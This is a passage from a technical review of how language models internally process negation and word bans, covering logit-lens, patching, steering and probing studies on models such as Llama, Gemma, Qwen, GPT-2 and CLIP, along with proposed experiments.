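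A large drop in a token's logit also needn't matter. If a component lowers the logit of a token with probability p by k and leaves the others unchanged, the new probability is

p e^(−k) / (1 − p + p e^(−k))

Subtracting k = 3 from a token's logit lowers its probability from 90 percent to about 31 percent, or from 0.1 percent to 0.005 percent. The two drops look identical in a list of lowered tokens, but only the drop from 90 percent could change the answer. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026), which trains a fixed set of additions to a model's logits, deals with this by measuring how much the additions change the log probabilities of the tokens the model produces.

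The lens can still be a good guide to the direct effects of late components. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared the lens's readings of three neurons in layer 10 with path patching and found essentially the same pattern, differing only in magnitude. Researchers studying negation could run the same check on the neurons that seem to lower the original answer. The check would be less useful for the attention output at layer 14 in Llama, because its effect probably depends on how later layers use it.

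Scoring can also cause errors. *Steering off Course* (2025) re-examined DoLa, a method based on the logit lens that had seemed to improve truthfulness. The original evaluation had treated scores similar to logits as log probabilities. These scores were all positive, so summing them over an answer favoured longer answers. Adding a constant to every logit also raised the benchmark results under this scoring, although it can't change any probability. Original and new answers often differ in length too ("New Delhi" and "Paris", for example), so studies of negation need proper log probabilities, which Yoon and colleagues use.

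Ablation and patching show that a component matters, but not how. Interpreting their results also requires good controls. In Gemma 3 4B, restoring five selected heads to their original values closed 29.5 percent of the gap, but restoring random heads from the same layers closed 12 percent. The effects of different components also don't add up. In Gemma 3 12B, restoring the selected heads and neurons together closed 35.2 percent of the gap, less than the 46.1 percent total from restoring them separately. Some of the neurons probably respond to the heads, so the two experiments partly measure the same effect. Self-repair can also make a component look less important than it is.

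Another weakness of steering is that the researcher chooses its strength. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they tried several values and had no principle for choosing among them. A null result at one layer is also weak evidence about other layers, as Llama's results show.

Subtracting a random vector would be a useful check, but Yoon and colleagues report random controls only for heads, neurons and subspaces. In translation, random vectors occasionally removed a negation. Subtracting one might likewise restore a strongly supported answer such as Madrid, so some of the restored answers may not depend on the particular direction subtracted.

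### Experiments that would decide

Four experiments would separate the accounts more directly. They are proposals, although Yoon and colleagues have run parts of some of them.

One is to measure the direct effect of each shift on every candidate. If s_i is the shift that "not" causes at the final position in question i, its direct effect on city t, relative to the average city, is

D_i(t) = s_i · W_U(t) − (1/K) Σ_k s_i · W_U(k)

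where the sum runs over all K cities. If the shift is only a signal, D_i should be close to zero for every city. If it directly promotes a default, D_i should be high for Paris in every question. If it directly excludes the original answer, D_i should be low for Madrid in the question about Spain and for Tokyo in the question about Japan. Using individual shifts avoids the loss from averaging, and path patching could confirm the results with the model's real normalisation.

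Another test is to move the shift from one question to another. Suppose a model answers "Paris" to "What is the capital of France?" and "Rome" to "What is not the capital of France?" Researchers could take the shift at the final position from the second question and add it to "What is the capital of Spain?"

| What the shift contains | Expected answer to the question about Spain |
|---|---|
| Only a general signal of negation | Paris, because later layers weaken Madrid and supply the favourite |
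| Only the exclusion of Paris | Madrid, with Paris less likely than before |
| A particular replacement | Rome |
| A general signal and the exclusion of Paris | A city other than Madrid or Paris |

If the answer was Rome, repeating the test with several donor questions would show whether the shift carried Rome as the replacement or Rome was just the model's next most likely answer. Nguyen and colleagues have moved average shifts between sentences and languages, and Yoon and colleagues have exchanged a few coordinates between original prompts, but neither experiment tests what an individual negation shift contains.

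The dispute about defaults needs prompts that keep the category fixed and vary only the excluded item, such as "A country that is not in Asia is", followed by the same prompt for Africa and Europe. For each candidate t and excluded region Y, one could split the change in score caused by "not" into

change(t, Y) = b_t + e(t, Y)

where b_t is the candidate's average change over all the regions. A pure default appears only in b_t. If the model takes account of Y, e(t, Y) should be lower for countries in Y than for countries outside it.

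Either suppression or construction could still produce that pattern, so the test also needs unrelated words such as "Tuesday". When Y is Asia, suppression should lower Asian countries relative to "Tuesday", while construction should raise the other countries relative to it. Yoon and colleagues' subspace experiment partly does this test, but it covers only four dimensions of the residual stream and only successful cases.

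Finally, researchers could apply both groups' methods to the same prompts in the same models. Llama 3.1 8B is the obvious choice because it has both base and instruction-tuned versions. The prompts should cover two-sided categories and open sets, and should be sentences to complete, which suit a base model. The benchmark of Yoon and colleagues already contains some, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not". Zhou and colleagues' token counts would need a control on the original prompts, both with and without "indeed", and Yoon and colleagues' analysis of components would need to include failures. If construction appeared in two-sided categories and defaults in open sets, in both versions of the model and with both methods, the difference in tasks would explain the disagreement. If the results changed with the version of Llama instead, instruction training would be the likelier cause.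 If they changed only with the method, at least one account would be partly a result of the method used.

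## When the instruction is not to say a word

Negation changes the conditions under which a sentence is true, while a ban such as "do not mention knives" restricts what the model may write (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026, *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*). If the question is "What is not the capital of Spain?", "Paris" is a good answer and "the city on the Manzanares" is a bad one, because that city is Madrid. If the question is "What is the capital of Spain? Do not use the word Madrid", "the city on the Manzanares" is a good answer and "Paris" is a bad one, because Madrid is still the true answer and only the word is banned.

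A ban also puts the forbidden word into the prompt. A copy-suppressing head like L10H7 in GPT-2 Small can then attend to the word, which it can't do when a question excludes Madrid without naming it. Models should therefore be most likely to suppress a word when they are told not to say it. But naming a word can also make a model more likely to repeat it, which researchers call priming. People who try not to think of a white bear can end up thinking of it more, and several studies of language models are named after the experiment that showed this.

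### How often the forbidden word appears

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested word bans on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers. The 2,500 prompts each have one obvious single-word answer. A fifth of them are idioms ("Spill the ___"), and the rest cover facts, common sense, simple descriptions and surreal sentences. Rana had another language model answer every prompt without seeing the intended word, and kept only the prompts where its answer matched that word. Each prompt asks for exactly one English word, and the version with the ban adds a sentence such as "Do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer", so the two versions differ by more than the word "not".

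The study's first version counted overlapping spellings of a word more than once, applied the final normalisation twice in the logit lens, and reused stored values that earlier patches had altered. It also omitted the chat format that the model expects, and it didn't check how often supposed signs of failure also appeared in successes. Rana corrected the code and reran every experiment, and the current results replace the earlier ones.

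The analysis starts from how likely the model is to give the forbidden word without a ban. Rana calls this semantic pressure and defines it as

P0 = Σ_v P(v) · P(end | v)

where v runs over the spellings of the word, such as "Paris" and "PARIS", with and without a space in front. The second factor is the probability that the word ends there, so "Parisian" doesn't count as "Paris". P1 is the same sum with the ban in the prompt, and P0 − P1 is how far the ban lowers the word's probability.

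Rana then drew 16 answers to each prompt with the ban, 40,000 in all.

| P0 | Prompts | Answers containing the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

A logistic curve summarises the trend:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 · P0))

where p is the predicted probability that an answer breaks the ban. For P0 = 0.1, the exponent is 2.95 − 0.276 = 2.674. Since e^2.674 is about 14.5, p is 1/15.5, or 6.5 percent. For P0 = 0.9, the exponent is 0.466 and p is 1/2.59, or 38.6 percent. Even at P0 = 1, where the model would certainly have said the word, the curve gives only 45 percent, so the ban works more often than not.

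Models also repeat confident answers more often under "not". But P0 predicts averages much better than individual cases. The curve fits the five group averages closely (R² = 0.93), while the corresponding measure for single answers is only 0.165, so other factors must determine most individual cases.

### Priming or failed suppression

A ban could fail because naming the word makes it more likely, or because the model lowers the word's score too little. To compare these explanations, Rana sorted the prompts by whether the model's answer contained the forbidden word despite the ban when it always picked the most likely token. The ban failed on 624 prompts and succeeded on 1,876.

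Where P0 was at least 0.8, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in the 465 successes but only 0.19 in the 438 failures. Where P0 was below 0.2, the probability fell by 0.02 in the 942 successes and rose by 0.41 in the 62 failures.

Rana points out that the sorting creates part of this gap. A word whose probability has fallen by 0.90 can hardly be the model's top answer, so that prompt can't count as a failure. Combining the two groups, weighted by number of prompts, avoids this problem and gives an average fall of about 0.56 at high P0 and close to zero at low P0. The ban therefore suppresses likely words on the whole, since a fall in probability means the word's logit has dropped relative to its competitors taken together. On average, it does little to words that were already unlikely.

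Attention to the forbidden word offers little support for priming, because it barely predicts whether the model will say the word. At the position where the model forms its answer, attention to the forbidden word exceeded attention to "Do not" in 90 percent of failures and 93 percent of successes. About 24 percent of prompts with this pattern fail, compared with 25 percent of prompts overall.

A better sign of priming is that the ban made the word more likely (P1 exceeds P0). This happened in 27.2 percent of failures and 12.8 percent of successes. Of the prompts where it happened, about 41 percent failed. In another 39.9 percent of failures, the probability fell by more than 0.1, but not by enough to prevent the failure. In the remaining 32.9 percent, it fell by 0.1 or less or stayed the same. So nearly three quarters of failures are cases of weak or absent suppression, and priming accounts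 for at most about a quarter.

Even that quarter may not all be due to naming the word. Any extra sentence in a prompt can shift the probabilities of unlikely answers, and looking only at failures with low P0 selects the prompts where they shifted towards the forbidden word. Rana compares only prompts with and without the ban. Banning an unrelated word in the same prompts would show how much of the increase comes from naming the original word.

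Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, make a stronger claim, that bans generally make the forbidden word more likely. They tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to one with 20 billion parameters, on prompts that state a topic, ban a word and then continue with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. Their main measure is

rebound = log₂ p(forbidden word now) − average log₂ p(forbidden word after the longest texts)

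This was positive soon after the ban in most models, and strongest when the text in between was related to the topic. But a word that has just occurred may be more likely than usual whether or not "do not mention" came before it, so a probability that falls with distance is weak evidence that the ban backfired. Mann and colleagues also compare the ban with a neutral prompt, but that prompt omits the whole instruction, including the forbidden word. To separate the effect of the ban from the effect of the mention, they would need a third prompt that mentions the word without banning it.

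### Where in the network the ban takes effect

Rana used the logit lens to follow the forbidden word through Qwen's layers. Its probability stays near zero until layer 22. In prompts with P0 of at least 0.8, it then climbs to 0.93 or 0.94 without the ban. With the ban, it reaches 0.86 in failures. In successes it peaks around layer 25 and falls back to 0.22, as it would if the model first retrieved the word and then pushed it down. (These figures are for the word's first token, which other words can share. This may be why the fall in successes is smaller here than the 0.90 for the whole word.)

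Direct logit attribution measures how much each part of the last layer, layer 27, adds to the forbidden word's logit when the same high-P0 prompts include the ban.

| Part of layer 27 | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Feed-forward block | +9.7 | +12.4 |

Without the ban, the two groups have nearly identical contributions. With it, attention pushes the word down 0.4 logits more in successes, and the feed-forward block raises it 2.8 logits less. Most of the difference in this layer therefore comes from weaker promotion rather than stronger suppression. Rana measures only the forbidden word's logit, so some of the −1.2 could be a shift shared by all words.

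The patching results are more informative about attention than these small numbers suggest. For 125 successes and 125 failures, Rana ran the prompt with the ban and, after a single layer, replaced the residual stream at the final position with its value from the run without the ban. The table shows the largest resulting change in the forbidden word's probability for each range of layers.

| Replaced after layer | Largest change in successes | Largest change in failures |
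|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | less than 0.01 either way | less than 0.01 either way |
| 18–19 | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| 20–23 | +0.06 | −0.14 |
| 24–25 | +0.07 | −0.15 |
| 26–27 | +0.38 | −0.14 |

Layer 27 is the last one, so replacing the vector there reproduces the output without the ban. The +0.38 for successes is therefore the ban's whole effect in reverse, and we can't infer the mechanism from it alone. Replacing the vector at layer 25 removes every trace of the ban from the final position, yet the forbidden word regains at most 0.07 of the 0.38. Layers 26 and 27 must suppress the word again, and the ban can reach them only through attention to earlier positions in the prompt.

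In successful cases, most of the suppression seems to depend on information that attention brings in at the last two layers. Replacing the attention output of any single layer changed the probability by at most 0.10, perhaps because another layer compensates, as in self-repair. The feed-forward blocks may also amplify this information, which is how Yan and Jia explain why models exclude earlier answers from lists. This would fit the small direct contribution of attention and the larger drop in the feed-forward block's support.

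In failures, replacing the vector lowers the word's probability, so the ban must have raised it on average in these prompts, even though only 27 percent of all failures show an increase. The sample probably explains the difference, because Rana balanced it across the five ranges of P0. About a fifth of the patched failures have a P0 below 0.2, where increases are typical, compared with a tenth of all failures. Replacing the vector at layer 24 already removes the whole increase, so the increase reaches the final position earlier than the suppression does.

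Mann and colleagues disabled heads one at a time in a model with over 1,000 of them. They found that 29.7 percent of heads lowered the forbidden word's probability and 26.7 percent raised it. The heads that lowered it most were around layers 8 to 13, and those that raised it most were in layers 12 to 17, the reverse of the order in Rana's patching results. Disabling a head also changes everything later layers do with its output, so the two orders aren't directly comparable. Mann and colleagues cite L10H7 as a head that lowers the probability of forbidden words, but McDougall and colleagues had studied it in ordinary text and the two-name task, without bans.

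### Absent from the text but recoverable inside the model

A model can obey a ban and still represent the forbidden concept. Ramnauth and Scassellati tested this with 17 concepts, including white bears, knives and passwords, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They started with neutral requests such as "Describe an arctic environment" and added an instruction to include a white bear, not to mention one, not to mention "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", or not to mention something unrelated, such as flowers.

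The bans kept the concept's name out of every text, whether they named the concept or only described it. The name appeared in 48.3 percent of texts when the instruction was to include it and in 10 percent when there was no instruction.

The researchers then trained linear classifiers to detect each concept in the model's activations. The classifiers' scores followed the order

mentioned > forbidden > absent

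so a forbidden concept was easier to recover than one that the prompt never raised, but harder than one the model was supposed to include. This is a weaker effect than the one in people, where trying to suppress a thought can make it more accessible than it would otherwise be. Ramnauth and Scassellati say explicitly that they didn't consistently find that stronger effect.

How long the concept persists across layers depends on which tokens are measured. At the last token, the difference between a forbidden and an absent concept was largest in layer 3 (0.278 on a scale from 0 to 1) and shrank in deeper layers. Averaged over all tokens, the difference was largest in layer 1 (0.632) and stayed high through almost the whole network. The second result is unsurprising if the average includes the words of the ban, because "white bear" is among them and a classifier can detect the concept there without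 finding a hidden thought.

The bans that only describe the concept are meant to answer this objection, and they also made the concept easier to recover, by up to 0.529 in layer 32. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT gave similar results. But "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" would suggest polar bears with or without "do not". The experiment has no matching instruction to include such a mammal, so it can't separate the effect of the ban from the effect of the description.

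The forbidden concepts influenced the texts only slightly. On a measure of similarity in meaning, texts written under a ban were 0.012 closer to the concept than texts written without any instruction. In one example, models told not to mention self-harm wrote about crisis management and safety planning instead. The study is correlational, so the lingering representation could help the model avoid the word, make avoiding it harder, or have no effect.

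A model can lower a word's score without erasing the word's concept. An attention head that lowers the score of "bear" has to identify that word, so suppression is compatible with the concept remaining recoverable and perhaps even requires it.

### Instructions not to think about something

An instruction can also concern a model's activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026; first published by Anthropic in 2025), Lindsey asked Claude models to write a given sentence and either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing it. Lindsey then measured the cosine similarity between the activations on the written sentence and a vector for that word, using the vectors of other unrelated words as a baseline.

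In all the Claude models tested, the activations were more similar to the word's vector under "think" than under "don't think". In most of the models, the similarity was above the baseline even under "don't think". The gap between the two instructions typically appeared in the second half of the network and narrowed towards the end. In the older Claude 3 models, the similarity was still above the baseline at the final layer. In Claude Opus 4.1, it had returned to the baseline by then, so the model represented aquariums in its middle layers but not in the layer that determines the output.

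Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, ran a version of this test on Gemma-3-27B, an open model that also accepts images. The model described a picture in a fixed sentence, "This is a photo of a" followed by the object's name, while the prompt told it either to imagine a second object or not to think about it. In layers 37 to 61, the activations were closer to the second object's vector under "imagine" than under the "not" instruction for 95 to 99 percent of 150 objects. For a third, unrelated object, the figure was 35 to 59 percent. Since the model wrote the same sentence under both instructions, differences in its wording can't explain the result.

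These experiments show that models respond internally to the difference between the two instructions, but not that "don't think" suppresses a concept. Both instructions contain the word "aquariums", so both may raise the similarity, with "think about aquariums" raising it a lot and "don't think about aquariums" a little. Anthropic has also described patterns in Claude, each linked to a particular word, that can be active even when the model doesn't write that word.

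Some of Lindsey's control prompts said that there is, or is no, such thing as aquariums. Others said that the user often, or doesn't often, thinks about them. With these prompts, the gap was much smaller or absent, so it depends on giving the model an instruction or incentive, and a negation near the word isn't enough to produce it. This is a reason for caution about treating bans and negated statements as one phenomenon, though a remark about whether aquariums exist also has little bearing on how to write an unrelated sentence.

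### Three ways to enforce a ban

In the party game Taboo, one player describes a word without using certain related words, and the others try to guess it. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, play it with 194 Italian cards. Both models had to avoid the forbidden words and anything from the same root. Without any constraint, only 34.0 percent of Gemma's descriptions happened to do so. The researchers then compared three methods:

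- Prompting lists the forbidden words in the instructions.
- Blocked decoding sets a forbidden word's logit to minus infinity, so the model can't produce it.
- SAE steering leaves the words out of the prompt and pushes the activations away from features associated with them.

Blocked decoding is pure suppression. If the blocked tokens had a total probability of p, every other token's probability is multiplied by 1/(1 − p), so the ratios between the remaining tokens don't change. Suppose the logits are 8 for Madrid, 5 for Paris and 4 for Tokyo. Blocking Madrid leaves Paris at 73.1 percent and Tokyo at 26.9 percent. Either city would be a correct answer to "Which city is not the capital of Spain?" But both would be wrong if the prompt were "Name the capital of Spain without saying 'Madrid'", because the model would still need to refer to Madrid in other words.

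One version of blocked decoding used a fixed list of tokens and could block far too many. It blocked 2,171 tokens for one card because the forbidden phrase contained the Italian words for "for" and "the". The other version, which the table uses, checked each whole word after the model had written it and, if necessary, went back and made the model choose again.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B obeyed the rules | Target among Gemma 3 4B's ten likeliest guesses | People guessed the target |
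|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 91.2% | 11.3% | 23.4% |
| Blocked decoding | 96.4% | 17.0% | 38.1% |
| SAE steering | 55.7% or 56.7% (the paper gives both) | 21.1% | 31.0% |

The first two columns cover Gemma's own descriptions, and the last combines descriptions from both models. Most of the remaining failures with blocked decoding occurred because the model used the target word itself, which its rules hadn't mentioned.

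Candussio and colleagues suggest that blocking makes the model paraphrase more precisely, while prompting makes its descriptions overcautious and vague. The evidence for this is thin. The human percentages match 15 of 64, 24 of 63 and 9 of 29 guesses, so chance could explain much of the difference.

The low compliance with SAE steering is more informative. Candussio and colleagues found one feature for each forbidden word by running the model on the Italian for "The forbidden word is", followed by the word. They averaged the features' vectors and steered away from the average at layer 29. This raised compliance by about 22 percentage points without naming any forbidden word, so steering can produce at least part of a ban's effect without the risk of priming. But it was far less reliable than telling the model not to use the words.

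Averaging may be part of the reason. If a card has five forbidden words whose feature vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the average has a component of only 1/5 along each. A larger steering strength could make up for that, but it would disturb the rest of the description more. It is also possible that the features represent the words without controlling whether the model writes them.

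### Do the two tasks use the same heads or directions?

None of these studies shows that they do. Rana patched whole layers and left individual heads to future work. Mann et al. disabled individual heads, but only under bans. Yoon et al. and Nguyen et al. took their negation directions from questions and sentences that contain "not", rather than from bans.

In Llama-3.1-8B, Zhou and colleagues found that attention around layer 14 is important for negated prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is". When Ramnauth and Scassellati compared bans on a concept with instructions to include it, attention to the concept's name increased most in head 4 of layer 14. This overlap is only suggestive, because the layer has 32 heads and more attention doesn't necessarily mean more effect on the output.

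Two studies of Qwen2.5 7B, however, suggest that late attention hurts performance on negated prompts but helps the model obey a ban. Zhou and colleagues got the best results on negated prompts when they cut off attention from layer 23 onwards, because late attention tended to bring back the original answer. Rana's patching results suggest that attention in layers 26 and 27 makes a ban work. The studies used different versions of the model, base and instruction-tuned, and different heads in the same layers could be responsible. The prompts could also explain the difference, since only the ban contains the exact word that a late head would have to suppress.

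To test whether negated questions and word bans share a direction, researchers could extract one from pairs like "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" and subtract it while the model answers Rana's prompts that ban a word. If the banned word returned much more often than after subtracting a random vector of the same length, both tasks would depend on a common signal. The tasks could still use different attention heads to act on that signal, so researchers would also have to disable the same heads in both tasks and compare how far the excluded word recovers.

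## Whether the findings carry over to other wordings, models and tasks

A negation direction can carry over to a new setting in three senses. Negated and original inputs may differ in a consistent way there, so that the direction can be found. The direction may have causal control, so that adding or subtracting it changes the output. It may also suppress the particular output that the negation excludes, by lowering that output's score.

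Finding a direction is easy, because inserting almost any word, such as "indeed", into many sentences shifts the activations in a partly consistent way. Using a direction to control the output is harder, though in translation this control carries over well from one language to another. To suppress the right output, the direction must have a different effect on each question, and researchers have found very little evidence of this outside the settings where they first looked for it.

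### Negation heads in GPT-2 Small

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, assembled 12,000 matched pairs of English sentences on eight subjects. The negated sentences contain "not", "never", "no", "does not", "doesn't", "cannot" or "can't". For each pair, the researchers measured how probable GPT-2 Small found the same next token t after the original and after the negated beginning. Their Negation Effect Score (NES) is

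NES = ln p(t | original) − ln p(t | negated)

so a positive score means that t is less likely after the negation.

| Subject of the sentences | Mean NES | Pairs with a positive NES |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 2.04 | 100.0% |
| Likes | 3.76 | 100.0% |
| Colours | 0.99 | 86.3% |
| Jobs | 1.30 | 83.7% |
| Abilities | 0.96 | 60.3% |
| Contents of containers | 1.88 | 55.0% |
| Possessions | 0.08 | 50.8% |
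| Vehicles | −2.26 | 24.6% |

Al Mofael and colleagues count every positive score as a failure, which would be right if t were a word that fits only the negated sentence. They don't say clearly which token t is, but both sentences in a pair share it, so the obvious choice is the original answer, such as "France" after "Paris is the capital of". In that case, "not" should produce a positive score, and the 100 percent failure rate for capitals would mean that negation lowered the original answer's probability every time, typically by a factor of about 8 (e^2.04 ≈ 7.7).

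The researchers then inserted attention outputs from the original run into the negated run, at the last token before the prediction. The effect was strongest in layers 4 to 6, especially for heads L5H11 and L4H4. Inserting the original outputs of these heads raised the NES, meaning that t became less likely after the negation. Setting the outputs of the most influential heads to zero also raised the NES, while zeroing randomly chosen heads had little effect.

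These results show that a few heads in the middle layers affect the prediction after a negation, but not in which direction. If t is "France", activity from the original sentence should have made it more likely, but it made it less likely. If t fits only the negated sentence, that result makes sense, but the researchers' explanation for the effect of zeroing the heads doesn't. They suggest that the heads favour affirmative statements, so removing them can help the model account for the negation. If so, removing them should have made t more likely.

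Zeroing eight of the heads had little effect on xNot360, a separate set of 360 natural sentence pairs. The mean NES fell from 0.762 to 0.755, a change of about 0.7 percent in the probability of t. Al Mofael and colleagues discuss why the effect reverses in natural text, but the difference may be too small to need an explanation.

The blogger 0xsoftboi, in *The model reads "not" — it just can't use it*, places the effect of negation earlier in GPT-2 Small, in layers 0 to 2. The two findings are compatible because the blogger replaced the vector at "not", which in the first layers nearly amounts to deleting the word, while Al Mofael and colleagues changed what reaches the end of the prompt. Information could leave "not" in the first layers and reach the end of the prompt in the middle layers. In four of the blogger's six prompts, "not" also raised the logit of the original answer, as with "animals"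 after "Dogs are not" (from 10.29 to 11.81). But six prompts are very few, and a higher logit doesn't show that the answer became more probable without the logits of competing words.

### Invented words as a control

Tariq, Cong and colleagues, in *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-2 Small's accuracy was close to random on artificial tasks that require logic. They attribute its answers to shallow cues from the words present. This is compatible with the evidence that "not" changes the model's probabilities, because Zhou and colleagues found both reliable shifts and near-chance accuracy in models more than 50 times as large.

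The main experiments of Tariq and colleagues use Gemma 2 27B and invented words. With real words, memorised associations can make a model look better or worse at negation than it is. After "Penguins cannot", a model may write "fly" because texts about penguins often mention flying, even if "cannot" has no effect on its output. After "Paris is not the capital of", it may write "France" because the association with Paris outweighs the negation, even though the model represents "not" internally.

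A prompt could state that a blick is not a dax, then ask whether a blick is a dax. The model learned nothing about blicks in training, so it can't answer from association. But it could still get the right answer by saying "no" whenever the prompt contains "not", so a good test also needs prompts in which the negation applies to something irrelevant to the question.

In Gemma 2 27B, Tariq and colleagues identified a small set of SAE features at layer 10 and used them to invert what they call the model's logical state. This is evidence of causal control in a larger model than the ones Nguyen and colleagues steered, although the published abstract doesn't say how often the inversion worked. The features activate on "no", "never", "fail" and the prefix "un-", so they don't merely detect one word. Ablating features in early layers also weakened later representations by about 40 percent. (Neuronpedia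 lists a feature at the same layer that its automatic label describes as "not, no, never, cannot", but nothing shows that it is one of theirs.)

Invented words are much less useful for testing suppression, because the model has no memorised answer for "not" to suppress. A model could handle every statement about invented things like "blicks" correctly and still answer "Madrid" when asked to name a city that is not the capital of Spain. Invented words also can't test whether "not" weakens retrieval, since the model has no stored facts about them to retrieve.

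### "Never", "rarely", "unhappy" and double negation

Most studies of negation directions use a narrow range of wordings. Nguyen and colleagues chose a single negator for each language to keep their sentence pairs clean. For example, their French sentences exclude "jamais" (never) and "rien" (nothing), and their Vietnamese ones exclude "chưa" (not yet). However, they did test the English direction on some new wordings. It came from sentences with "be" or a modal verb, such as "will not finish", while the test sentences were longer and included forms like "did not testify". Subtracting the direction still removed the negation in 88.4 to 99.5 percent of the English test sentences, depending on the model. The same direction also worked on Chinese sentences with 没有 as well as 不, although the published rates don't separate the two.

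Yoon and colleagues computed their direction by averaging over "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means", so its success doesn't show that a direction computed from "not" alone would work for "never". People don't all read "never" as a plain substitute for "not" either. Three people judged whether each negated question still negated the whole original statement, and all three agreed on 71 percent of the questions with "never", compared with 77 percent overall.

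In GPT-2 Small, Al Mofael and colleagues found that zeroing the same heads raised the NES for "never", "does not", "doesn't", "cannot" and "can't". They chose the heads using a mixture of these five forms, so the result shows that the heads matter for all five, but not whether heads chosen using one form would also matter for the others. They both chose and tested the heads on sentences about abilities.

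If a model's vocabulary contains "unhappy" as a single token, there is no separate negator for an attention head to copy from, and the model can learn the word's meaning the same way it learns the meaning of "sad". If the vocabulary splits the word into "un" and "happy", the model has to combine the pieces. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) tested whether GPT-4, LLaMA-2-13B and Flan-T5-xxl recognise negative prefixes and suffixes by asking them whether a given word contains negation. Some of the words were invented, with stems such as "vibble" and "drok". The test covered only the models' answers, not their activations.

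There is less evidence from inside models. Apart from Tariq and colleagues' features, the closest evidence comes from the translation study, where subtracting the direction reversed words like "unwilling" and "rarely". But those words were in the output, and the Chinese input contained an explicit 不.

| Wording of the input | Tests of models' answers | Evidence from inside models |
|---|---|---|
| "never" | Yoon and colleagues | Al Mofael and colleagues, Tariq and colleagues; pooled with "not" by Yoon and colleagues |
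| "cannot", "can't", "doesn't" | Al Mofael and colleagues | Al Mofael and colleagues |
| "un-" | *Revisiting subword tokenization* | Tariq and colleagues |
| "fail" | None of these studies | Tariq and colleagues |
| "rarely", "without" | None of these studies | None of these studies |
| Double negation | None of these studies | None of these studies |

Double negation would be an especially informative test. In standard English, two negations roughly cancel, as in "It is not true that Paris is not in France", so their polarities multiply to give (−1) × (−1) = +1. If each "not" only added the direction d to the activation, a sentence with two negations would contain 2d and look more negated than a sentence with one. To represent the cancellation, the model would need components that respond to the combination of negations, as it does to combine polarity with truth.

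Researchers could use steering to test whether the direction marks a sentence as negated or reverses its polarity. They would add the direction to an already negated sentence, such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight". The translation should stay negated if the direction is a marker and become affirmative if it reverses polarity. Nguyen and colleagues added the direction only to affirmative sentences, where the result would be the same either way. Al Mofael and colleagues list double negation among their plans for future work.

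### A direction that image search doesn't use

CLIP and similar image-text models turn a caption and an image into one vector each and score the match by the dot product of the vectors. People use them to search for photos by description. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined why a search for "umbrella and no person" returns photos with people in them.

CLIP's text encoder has a fairly consistent negation direction. Subtracting the vector for a caption "X" from the vector for "not X" gave similar differences across many objects, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62. When photos were scored using only the difference for an object, a photo without the object scored higher than one with it 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

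With the full caption "no X", however, photos without the object won only 11.2 percent of the time. Photos containing the object won 88 percent of the time when the caption was "a X", so if "no" had no effect, photos without it would win the remaining 12 percent. The actual result is close to that, which means CLIP treats "no person" much like "a person".

Alshehri and colleagues explain this by splitting the caption's vector t into a part along the vector for the object and a remainder. The score for an image vector v then splits in the same way:

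v · t = v · t_object + v · t_rest

The remainder can reverse the first part's ranking of two images only if it favours the lower-ranked image by more than the first part separates them. In the invented example below, the remainder is too small to do this, but multiplying it by 5 makes it large enough.

| Invented example for "no person" | Object part | Remainder | Score | Score with remainder × 5 |
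|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo with a person | 0.20 | −0.01 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Photo without a person | 0.12 | +0.01 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

In CLIP, amplifying the remainder raised the success rate for "no X" from about 12 to 66 percent. Amplification didn't help with "neither A nor B", because the remainder favoured photos that contained the objects. Used alone, the remainder ranked those photos correctly only 17 percent of the time. Five versions of CLIP with additional training on negated captions scored only 9.3 to 19.0 percent on "no X". A simple calculation outside the model scored 88.7 percent by estimating the probability p that the object is present and ranking photos by 1 − p.

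So a consistent direction can exist, and even point the right way, without excluding anything. But CLIP's score is computed directly from the final vectors, with no later layers to turn a negation signal into an exclusion. The direction can therefore have only a direct effect, and any useful exclusion has to come from the part of the difference that varies with the object. Language models do have later layers, so the failure in CLIP doesn't imply that they must fail too.

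### From one task to another

Yoon and colleagues averaged their negation direction over all six sets of questions, weighting each set equally. Since every task contributed to the average, the direction's alignment with the individual shifts doesn't show how well a direction from one task would work on another.

Models' behaviour differs widely between the sets. Qwen3.5 9B changed its answer in 66.2 percent of cases on the image questions of PTR, but in only 24.5 percent on the reasoning questions of SynthWorlds. PopQA and RippleEdits both test factual knowledge, PopQA with questions and RippleEdits with sentences to complete. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 58.1 percent of cases on PopQA and 31.1 percent on RippleEdits. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 43.3 and 13.5 percent, whereas Qwen3.5 9B did about equally well on both. The form of the prompt may explain part of the gap, though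 the facts differ too. Training can carry over between tasks, as ALiT did from PopQA to the other five sets, but that evidence concerns the answers and not the direction.

Nobody in these studies applied a translation direction to questions, or a question direction to translation. Gemma 3 12B would suit this experiment because both groups examined it. The translation direction worked best at the verb in layer 17, and the question direction at the final token around layer 25. A transfer could fail because of this difference, so researchers would need to extract both directions at the same layer and token position. A successful transfer would show that the same direction can control negation in both tasks. To show suppression as well, the transferred direction would have to lower Madrid's score relative to other cities in the question about Spain, and Tokyo's in the question about Japan.

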